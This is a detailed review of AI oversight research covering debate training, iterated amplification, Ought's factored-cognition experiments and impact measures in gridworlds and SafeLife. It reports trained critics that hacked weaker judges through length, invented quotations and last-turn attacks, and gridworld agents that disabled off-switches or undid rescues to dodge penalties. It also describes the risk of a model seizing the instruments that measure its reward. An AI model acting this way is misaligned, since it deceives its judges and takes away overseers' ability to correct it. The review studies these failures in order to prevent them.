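The hope in the 2018 proposal was that both debaters would argue truthfully. Kenton's team doesn't require this of Bob. In a companion post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would still deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The method still works as intended when Bob lies, provided Alice's answers improve.

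Bob did lie, or at least bluster. The standard prompt instructed him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In some critiques, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. In others, he quibbled about the wording of the problem or announced a catastrophic flaw in bold type and capital letters. He also invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge.

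In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed, probably because Alice was by then losing whether its solution was right or wrong, so the reward no longer distinguished between the two. The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but left Bob's hidden reasoning unrestricted. Training was stable with these limits. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate without such restrictions will by default teach the debaters to hack the judge.

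Explaining a subtle error may take more than the 150 words the limit allows. OpenAI's human debaters had run into the same problem with their character limit.

To find out whether Bob lacked the ability to do better, the team froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So Bob could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge is too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The task may also be part of the difficulty. The judge has to rule on the final answer, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still end with the right number. Ruling that out requires solving the problem again.

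At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model. They also used a generator, a critic and a weaker judge, and the generator's accuracy again rose. But the judge became worse at judging, because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right and attacked it only in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

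Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues used MATH, a collection of easier problems that their model could mostly solve and judge before training. Kenton and colleagues believe this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The DeepMind team had stronger models and harder problems, so both Alice and Bob still had something to learn. This explanation is plausible, because a critic who faces mostly correct solutions can do better only by misleading the judge, but it is probably incomplete. Kenton's own critic dominated the game when its output had no length limit, even with hard problems and a stronger model. In both experiments, the critic also moved after seeing the solution and had no reason to admit when it was correct.

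The generator's accuracy can therefore rise while the judge gets worse. Developers who care only about the first answer may accept that. It is harder to accept in a safety case, where the judge's reliability is part of the evidence that the first answer is correct on questions nobody can check.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many candidates and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

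In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, using critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse. Selecting among samples applies less pressure than training. It can't teach a model a trick that works on every problem, so an untrained critic may be good enough when outputs are only selected but fail after thousands of training updates. Arcadia's main set had only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit. If an untrained critic did turn out to be enough, the gains would come from giving the judge a second opinion and would have little to do with the equilibrium at the centre of the theory.

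### An attempt that did not learn

None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate, the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on it in *When Debate Fails*. Their prover and estimator began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and debated claims about long reading passages. Larger commercial models judged whether subclaims were true.

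The estimator trained on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and perfect forecasts give 0. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the score fluctuated without clearly improving, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent. The prover's reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

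Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not match the way language models learn, and that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They also write that the results should not count as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. The limitations they list support this caveat better than they support the conclusion. The models were small, the debates were shallow, the training did not reward sensible subclaims, and no test measured obfuscation, the problem the protocol was invented to solve.

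Guan and Hou's measurements point to a simpler failure, which is that the prover's behaviour stayed almost identical to the original model's throughout. Training updated the prover only every fifth round, about 20 times in 100 rounds, and penalised it for moving away from where it started. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment can't show where the incentives lead. In the transcript that Guan and Hou print, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator answers close to 0.5 each time, although it is given the passage. This suggests that the models struggle with the reading, which would prevent them from playing the game well under any incentives.

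The game also differed from the theorem's zero-sum game, in which the judge rules only on the last claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator separately, with a verdict on every subclaim. This should have made the estimator's task easier, so the failure to learn is informative about the models. But because of this difference, the experiment did not test whether the zero-sum rewards work.

### Why a failed experiment rarely refutes the theory

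Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments don't straightforwardly refute hypotheses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pierre Duhem*). A physicist who predicts a reading relies on the hypothesis, the instruments and other theories. If the reading differs from the prediction, at least one of these is wrong, but logic alone doesn't identify which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all claims to knowledge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

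For Guan and Hou's experiment, the reasoning runs as follows. Let T be the claim that training on prover-estimator debate produces honest provers and well-calibrated estimators. To predict what the experiment should show, one also has to assume that:

- the models can understand the passages and split claims sensibly;
- the commercial models' verdicts are accurate;
- the updates are large and frequent enough to change behaviour;
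- the rewards match those in the protocol;
- the questions have stable arguments.

If T and all five assumptions are true, the estimates should improve. They did not, so T or at least one of the assumptions is false. The data cast doubt on the models' ability and on the updates, and Guan and Hou found the verdicts noisy. The rewards differed from the protocol by design. With so many assumptions in doubt, the result hardly lowers the probability of T.

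The theorem isn't among the six because it would remain true even if no training method found the debaters it describes. Guan and Hou are right that an equilibrium need not be learnable. Buhl and colleagues had already listed this as an open question in their safety case.

Blaming the assumptions for a failed prediction can be good science. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, they questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet they named Vulcan, but no such planet existed and the fault lay with Newton's theory. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart because anyone with a telescope could check for the new planet independently of the orbit it was meant to explain.

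The assumptions about debate training can also be checked separately, and Guan and Hou propose a sensible order. Researchers would first confirm that the verdicts on simple claims are consistent, then measure whether the prover's subclaims follow from the claim above them. Next they would train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two players compete, with obfuscated arguments as the last test. The DeepMind team did something similar on a small scale by training Bob with correct answers, which showed that the problem was not an inability to spot errors. If capable players passed all the earlier checks, changed substantially during training and still drifted towards false answers, it would be much harder to explain the result without concluding that the learning claim is false.

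Kenton's experiment succeeded under conditions that none of the proofs about debate covers. Its debates consisted of one critique, or a critique and a rebuttal, with a word limit that appears in no theorem and a critic that often argued in bad faith. The success is good evidence that an opponent can slow reward hacking in mathematics, but it provides very little evidence about whether honest debaters can win when the argument is too long for anyone to check.

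## What happened to iterated amplification?

In *iterated amplification*, the overseer splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the model being trained, whereas the judge in a debate gets help from two models that are trying to beat each other. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small computational problems. Christiano, who also worked on the debate proposal, had been developing the idea since about 2016.

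### A loop of delegation and imitation

A person, H, receives a question and writes subquestions whose answers would help. Copies of a model, X, answer them, and H uses these answers to settle the original question. X then learns to give the same final answer without the subquestions. H works with copies of the improved X, and together they can answer slightly harder questions. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, so H has to handle only a small share of the questions.

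Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Here is how part of that choice could go, using invented figures.

In the first round, X's answers are useless, so the person answers only questions they can manage alone. Asked "What does a comparable line cost per kilometre?", they look up an earlier rail line that cost $2 billion for 20 kilometres and answer $100 million. They work out from another record that tunnels add about half to the cost. X trains on many answers like these until it can answer such questions itself.

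In the second round, the question is what the first design will cost to build. The person knows the line is 15 kilometres long and runs through tunnels. They ask X for the cost per kilometre and how much tunnels add to it, and X outputs $100 million and 50 percent. The person multiplies 15 by $100 million by 1.5 and gets $2.25 billion. X is then trained to produce such estimates in one step. When somebody later asks which design is cheaper overall, the person can get the construction cost from X with a single question and concentrate on maintenance, or on how to weigh present costs against costs in thirty years.

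Each round needs to bring only a small gain. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from the team.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess in a similar way. It searched possible continuations for a better move than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network to match the result of the search. But AlphaZero's search aimed at winning, which a program can check. Amplification has no such outside standard, so a good answer is whatever the person concludes with the copies' help, including any value judgements they make along the way.

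### Humans consulting HCH

If X imitated the team perfectly and the loop never stopped, X would answer as a person would if they could consult copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on forever. Christiano defined this endless tree in January 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Researchers could reason about HCH as the ideal that amplification approaches, even though nobody could run it.

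Even a finite tree would be enormous. If each person works for one day and has ten helpers, a tree with ten levels requires more than a billion days of work. Christiano once guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, provided its members could pass on references to results they had not read. Another forum member objected that nobody in the tree could become fluent in calculus in the one day they have.

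HCH is only a definition, and the case for amplification rested on two further hopes. The first, a modelling claim called the *factored cognition* hypothesis, was that splitting up a task loses nothing essential, so the tree can do whatever a model trained by other means can do. If this is false, developers have a reason to prefer more capable but less safe methods. The second, a learning claim, was that imitation preserves alignment, meaning that if every member of the team is trying to help the person, a model trained to imitate the team will try to help too.

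Imitation is imperfect, and errors can build up. Suppose X gets 99 percent of the simplest questions right, each harder question depends on two answers from the level below, and the errors are independent. An answer four levels up depends on 16 simple ones and is right only about 85 percent of the time, even if X makes no new mistakes in imitating the team.

### Five tasks without people

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took the place of H. One task used a list that gives the next item for each of 64 items, and the goal was to find the item a given number of steps ahead, up to 63. The program could look up single steps, so it could handle two or three steps without help. For longer distances, it used X to find the item halfway, then used X again from there. Once X had learned two and three steps, the program and X together could handle up to seven, then 15, 31 and 63. Other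 tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training the same kind of network directly on correct answers. With amplification, the network learned all five tasks almost as fast, but used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Accuracy fell only slightly from one level of difficulty to the next, so errors did not build up as badly as they might have.

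This was good evidence that the loop can be stable. That was not obvious, because the model starts with random answers and learns from a team made up largely of its own copies. But each task had a known, exact way of splitting it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Because a program took the place of the person, the experiments also could not show whether imitation preserves anyone's intentions.

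### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, an American research non-profit, tested factored cognition with people in place of the models. It already had one encouraging result from computer science. Its engineer Derek Elkins built a system that records how a person splits up a question and reuses the method when the same pattern returns. After Elkins worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation, the system could evaluate every other expression by itself (Ought, 2018). In principle, then, a finite number of small human steps can carry out any computation. But people usually can't say what computation they perform when they understand a paragraph.

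In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with groups of seven to ten people. In six of them, the groups worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions, each participant saw one small piece of the work for about 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, and summed up factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

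That autumn, Ought also ran a programming relay, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of math problems that usually require writing a program. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left code and notes for a player new to the problem. The 103 players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

The relay did better than this result suggests. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so many problems got little more time than one person would have needed. On one unsolved problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in ten minutes. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document.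 The same player made progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion, because the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

In March 2019, Ought switched from building answers piece by piece to checking them piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a setup in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a critic thought of a music album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge had to decide, in the same way, which expert's answer to believe. One of the resulting trees of questions ran for more than two months, and 22 people completed 195 assignments without reaching a verdict. Ought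 then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as debate does. It had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) reported a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgements.

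| What participants judged | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, step by step | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51 percent. Ought also chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, which makes the results look better. With three other settings, step-by-step accuracy ranged from 55 to 67 percent. Ought had too little data to tell whether adding subclaims to the quotations helped.

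Participants disagreed widely about individual steps. Because an argument passes only if every step does, such disagreement can lead judges to reject a sound argument. If judges accept a sound step 80 percent of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41 percent of the time.

Other mistakes are harder to blame on noisy judges. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a 200-character quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph showed that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality. Ought hoped that larger trees would help with cases like these.

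Ought never reported results from the larger trees. It ended the experiments on checking arguments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, the alignment writer Wei Dai asked whether this was the last report, since the results seemed inconclusive and Ought had talked of further experiments. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored cognition among the "yet unproven approaches" that AI would probably need to outdo people at hard qualitative questions.

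Elicit then became a research assistant built on language models, starting with the features announced in Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*. By August 2022, about 10,000 people used it each month. Ought called its design "an implementation of factored cognition". To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system breaks the question into smaller ones until a model only has to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought said it focused on a product partly because this gave the team faster feedback, but the question the experiments were meant to answer remained open.

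### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise entire novels, although the models could read only 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book.

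People trained the model by summarising single passages or groups of passages, and by choosing the better of two summaries. They could do this without reading the whole book. Without decomposition, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much. After training on only the first branch of each book's tree of summaries, the model could summarise the rest.

The summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5 percent of books. Many others left out important details or missed the broader context. The most heavily trained model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with the 2008 election and omitted his childhood and early career, which take up much of the best human summary. Decomposition may have contributed to such gaps. A model summarizing an early chapter is given summaries of the preceding text but nothing from later chapters, so it can't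 identify a small detail that will matter at the end.

Wu and colleagues name Christiano's 2018 paper as a direct inspiration, so the project's link to amplification is documented. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang had also helped Ought with its work in 2019. However, the project was a fairly easy test of factored cognition, because cutting a book into consecutive passages requires no insight. The finished model also had to go through the whole tree for every new book, whereas amplification is meant to produce a model that no longer needs the tree.

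### Why Christiano became less optimistic

Christiano, who invented the method, later wrote that until mid-2017 it had seemed plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018, Christiano thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. Christiano had therefore lost much of that optimism before the paper with the five tasks appeared in October 2018, and before the first experiments with people.

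The main difficulty was handling knowledge that comes from data rather than reasoning. Suppose the people in the tree speak only English and must translate from a language none of them knows. An ordinary model can learn to do this from a large collection of texts, but its skill depends on many statistical patterns that English speakers could not reconstruct by splitting a sentence into subquestions.

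Christiano's first answer was that the tree could do the learning itself. Two groups of members would each study half of the texts, and the members above them would combine the findings. But the intermediate findings would be too large for the model to memorise, and recreating them for every new question would take too much computation. Without them, nobody could check the reasons for the final translation. Obfuscated arguments were another reason to doubt that very large trees would work.

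Christiano says these problems took time to sink in, partly because of a move to applied work in 2016 and partly because it was still unclear what a safe system would have to do. The translation example had come up at a workshop around that time. It is a counterexample to the hope that decomposition loses nothing essential, at least for a tree that can't itself learn from data, but it does not show that imitation fails to preserve alignment.

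Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has always doubted that any of the algorithms in this family would work very well. John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected that large groups struggle to work out which part of the work caused a success or a failure, and he expected a tree of human imitators to have the same trouble. He was replying to Christiano and colleagues, who had pointed out that teams of people often outperform individuals, even though people have conflicting interests that copies of one model would not have.

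Wei Dai objected that economists trace most such inefficiency to conflicting interests, so the comparison may not apply to copies of one person. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people had many coordination problems even when everyone shared the same goals. People also tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and a model that imitates people could learn to do the same. These points weaken the support that the analogy with organisations gives amplification, but they don't settle how a tree of copies would behave.

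### Did Ought's results count against amplification?

*Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question posted on an alignment forum, argues that people need not give up on the method. Ought asked people to finish each subtask quickly, but amplification doesn't require this, and the person in the loop could spend a week on each question. Models also work much faster than volunteers, so a tree of subtasks that 22 people couldn't complete in two months might be routine for a computer. Ought seems to have chosen tests whose success would have supported a safety argument, which is much harder than showing that decomposition helps at all.

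This defence works better for the relay than for the film reviews. The false claim about high-school activists got through because nobody who judged it could see enough of the review at once, and faster workers would have the same problem. Letting each worker see more would help, but more of the thinking would then happen inside a single worker, where the overseer can't inspect it.

One defender of amplification argues that most of the evidence is favourable, citing *sandwiching* experiments. In these, the model knows more than the participants but less than an expert, and researchers test whether the participants can use it to reach expert-level answers. The 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was a sandwiching experiment, but a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues casts doubt on how much its participants scrutinised the chatbot. The study also covered only one round of help, while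 amplification depends on repeating the step many times.

The same defender expects each aligned model to help people align a slightly more capable successor. A researcher at Anthropic replied that the difference between one model and the next may keep growing, which would make each step harder than the last. Another researcher disputed this because progress has been roughly linear on an index built from benchmark scores. Neither measure shows how hard it is to supervise the next model.

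In 2023, Christiano still thought it unlikely that amplification or debate would work for arbitrarily capable systems without major conceptual progress. But there was little sign yet that these limits would matter in practice for systems only modestly more capable than people. He also thought that working on decomposition with GPT-3 had been premature, and that methods based on decomposition had become a core part of the leading laboratories' default approach to alignment.

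### What other methods took over

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which is closely related to amplification. Models help a person evaluate another model's work, and that model is trained using the person's verdicts as its reward. It can then help evaluate the next model's work. To judge a long computer program, for example, the person might have one assistant look for security holes and another compare the program with its specification. Unlike amplification, which trains a model to imitate the assisted person's answers, recursive reward modelling trains it to produce work that the assisted person approves of.

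The connection between the two is documented, and Wu and colleagues drew on both. But Christiano thought the arguments for their safety were fairly different. A model rewarded for results can use knowledge its overseers lack, but a very capable model might get the most reward by taking control of the instruments that measure the results. Having overseers judge its plans before it acts reduces this danger, but then the model can't benefit from good ideas they don't understand. Christiano preferred to rely more on judging plans, and thought Leike saw a larger role for judging results.

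OpenAI later trained models to write critiques that help human raters find flaws. In 2023, Wei Dai asked whether this work continued debate and recursive reward modelling, and Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, confirmed that OpenAI planned to keep pursuing these directions. The critique work therefore has a documented link to those two proposals, but only an indirect one to amplification. Like amplification, it uses models to help the overseer, but it doesn't require anyone to split up the task.

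Developers also let a model spend extra computation on a problem, select its best answers and train it to produce such answers more directly. This closely resembles the loop of amplification and imitation, but the resemblance doesn't show that the method came from amplification. AlphaZero had used a similar loop in 2017, and Christiano and colleagues described their own method as closely related to it. When an automatic checker selects the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming, it provides the outside standard that amplification was designed to do without. This training may make the model much more capable, but no person's judgement guides each step, so Christiano's argument that imitation preserves alignment does not apply.

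## What did toy worlds show about impact measures, and why did the work stop?

Debate and amplification help people judge an AI system's work. *Impact measures* address what people leave out of their instructions. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, but may not think to say so, and couldn't list everything else the robot should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for a formula that would penalise large side effects of any kind, including those the designers hadn't thought of.

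In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave an AI's objective with an impact penalty the general form U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. A very capable system told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. If R measured impact well, the system would instead filter a few more messages and change little else.

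Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to measure an AI's impact, R, by comparing the world with one in which nobody had switched the AI on. In one version, designers would describe the world by billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would grow with the AI's expected effect on the probabilities of the values these quantities could take. A system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. But tiny actions can also have large effects, and an AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits might tip a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein didn't want to count this as high impact, so they based R on what the AI can predict.

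Designers had no safe way to choose μ, the weight on the impact penalty. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a single step might take the AI from inaction straight to dangerous behaviour. There might even be no setting that was both safe and useful, since the mere news that an AI had done something could influence economic policy or later AI research.

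### How each failure changed the formula

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested penalties in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. The paper divided a penalty into a *baseline*, the state of the world used for comparison, and a *deviation measure*, the rule for scoring how far the actual state is from the baseline.

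The obvious baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, no action can bring back the starting state. Agents with a penalty based on this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. This interference scores 0, and the best behaviour scores 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

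Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in both, but it creates another, called *offsetting*. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. They scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

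The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized only once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But an action can also do damage later. A vase is still intact a moment after the agent puts it on the belt, so the penalty has to compare two forecasts, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

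The deviation measure caused a separate failure. A simple measure bases the penalty on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If returning is impossible, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it sideways, where it remains movable, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so both received the same penalty and the agent chose the shorter route.

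*Relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. With s for the current state, s′ for the baseline and R(s; x) for how easily the agent can get from s to state x, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where N is the number of states. Suppose a world consists of three vases, each either intact or broken, which gives eight states. If R is 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest, breaking one vase puts four states out of reach and costs 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach and costs 0.875. The penalty now grows with the damage, but ever more slowly, and the first vase costs more than the other two together. In the box world, the measure was enough to make the agent push the box sideways.

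### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought that researchers were wrong to define impact as a change in the world. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but matters much less than one that destroys people's homes. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals and introduced *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Turner called AUP "a closed-form solution to low impact". According to one of the post's theorems, an agent can't change how well it could pursue its own goal without also changing how well it could pursue some other goal.

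Researchers usually cite the version in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). Besides its task, the agent has a set of *auxiliary* goals, which designers can generate at random. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

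- Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|
- Scale(s) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)
- R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 4 and 6 if it does nothing, so the scale is their sum, 10. Walking straight through a vase earns a reward of 1.0 and leaves the goals worth 2 and 6. Walking around the vase earns 0.8, because it takes longer, and leaves them worth 4 and 5.5.

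| Action | Reward | Penalty ÷ scale | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Walk round it | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The two routes score the same when 1 − 0.2λ = 0.8 − 0.05λ, which gives λ ≈ 1.33. Below that value the agent breaks the vase, and between 1.33 and 16 it walks round. Above 16, both routes score less than zero, so the agent stands still. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, and designers can calculate the useful range here only because they know about the vase.

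AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to disable its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves every auxiliary goal worth zero. Disabling the switch raises all those values, so it counts as a gain. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising gains can also get in the way of changes people want.

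### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, some taken from earlier work. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet already on its way to someone. They also changed parts of the formula one at a time to find out which mattered.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
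| AUP without planning ahead | Off-switch |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

In the crate world, five auxiliary goals were enough, even though they were random and nobody had told the agent about crates or vases. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, so even a few random ones are likely to be affected.

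The success is less impressive because the full version passed the off-switch test only by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The version that learned by trial and error, as most reinforcement learning agents do, compared only one step at a time. In a simplified case with the paper's settings, an auxiliary goal of staying on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it waits a step, because it can still disable the switch on the next one. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the action decides whether anyone can turn the agent off.

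λ was 0.67 in the main tests. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. In the vase example, however, the agent kept moving until λ reached 16. A setting that works in one world may therefore stop the agent from acting in another.

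### What a toy world can establish

These gridworlds were useful for refuting claims. If someone proposes the starting state as a baseline, the sushi world is a counterexample anyone can run. The failure follows from the formula, so a more capable agent would interfere more reliably. Researchers can also compute the best behaviour in a world of a few dozen states, so they can rule out poor learning as the cause of a bad result.

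Passing the tests is much weaker evidence. Each gridworld contains one side effect that its designers had already thought of, but an impact measure has to handle the ones nobody thought of. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that avoiding these failures was "a bare minimum" and that there might be others. They described one themselves, involving a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty would ignore any damage the crash would have caused, such as coffee spilled on the seats. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned more generally that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections to it, which may happen before it is safe.

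The tests also don't show that AUP's central idea is better than reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains in reachability. The comparison therefore supports those two choices but leaves open whether designers should measure impact by states or by goals. AUP does have a practical advantage, because it needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is a trillion pairs in a world with a million states.

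### SafeLife

It was unclear whether impact measures would work in larger worlds. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), by another group, notes that earlier studies had mostly used simple gridworlds. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had built a harder test called SafeLife, based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

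*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward didn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by the damage to these patterns. A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, and a disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has left.

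Random goals of the kind used in the gridworlds would have been far too hard to learn. Instead, the agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number served as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty, whose weight, λ, rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

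| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method, which penalised every change from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP on two of the four tasks but always earned less reward. It usually earned none where new cells appeared at random. AUP was the only method tested that reduced side effects on all four tasks and still earned a competitive reward on most.

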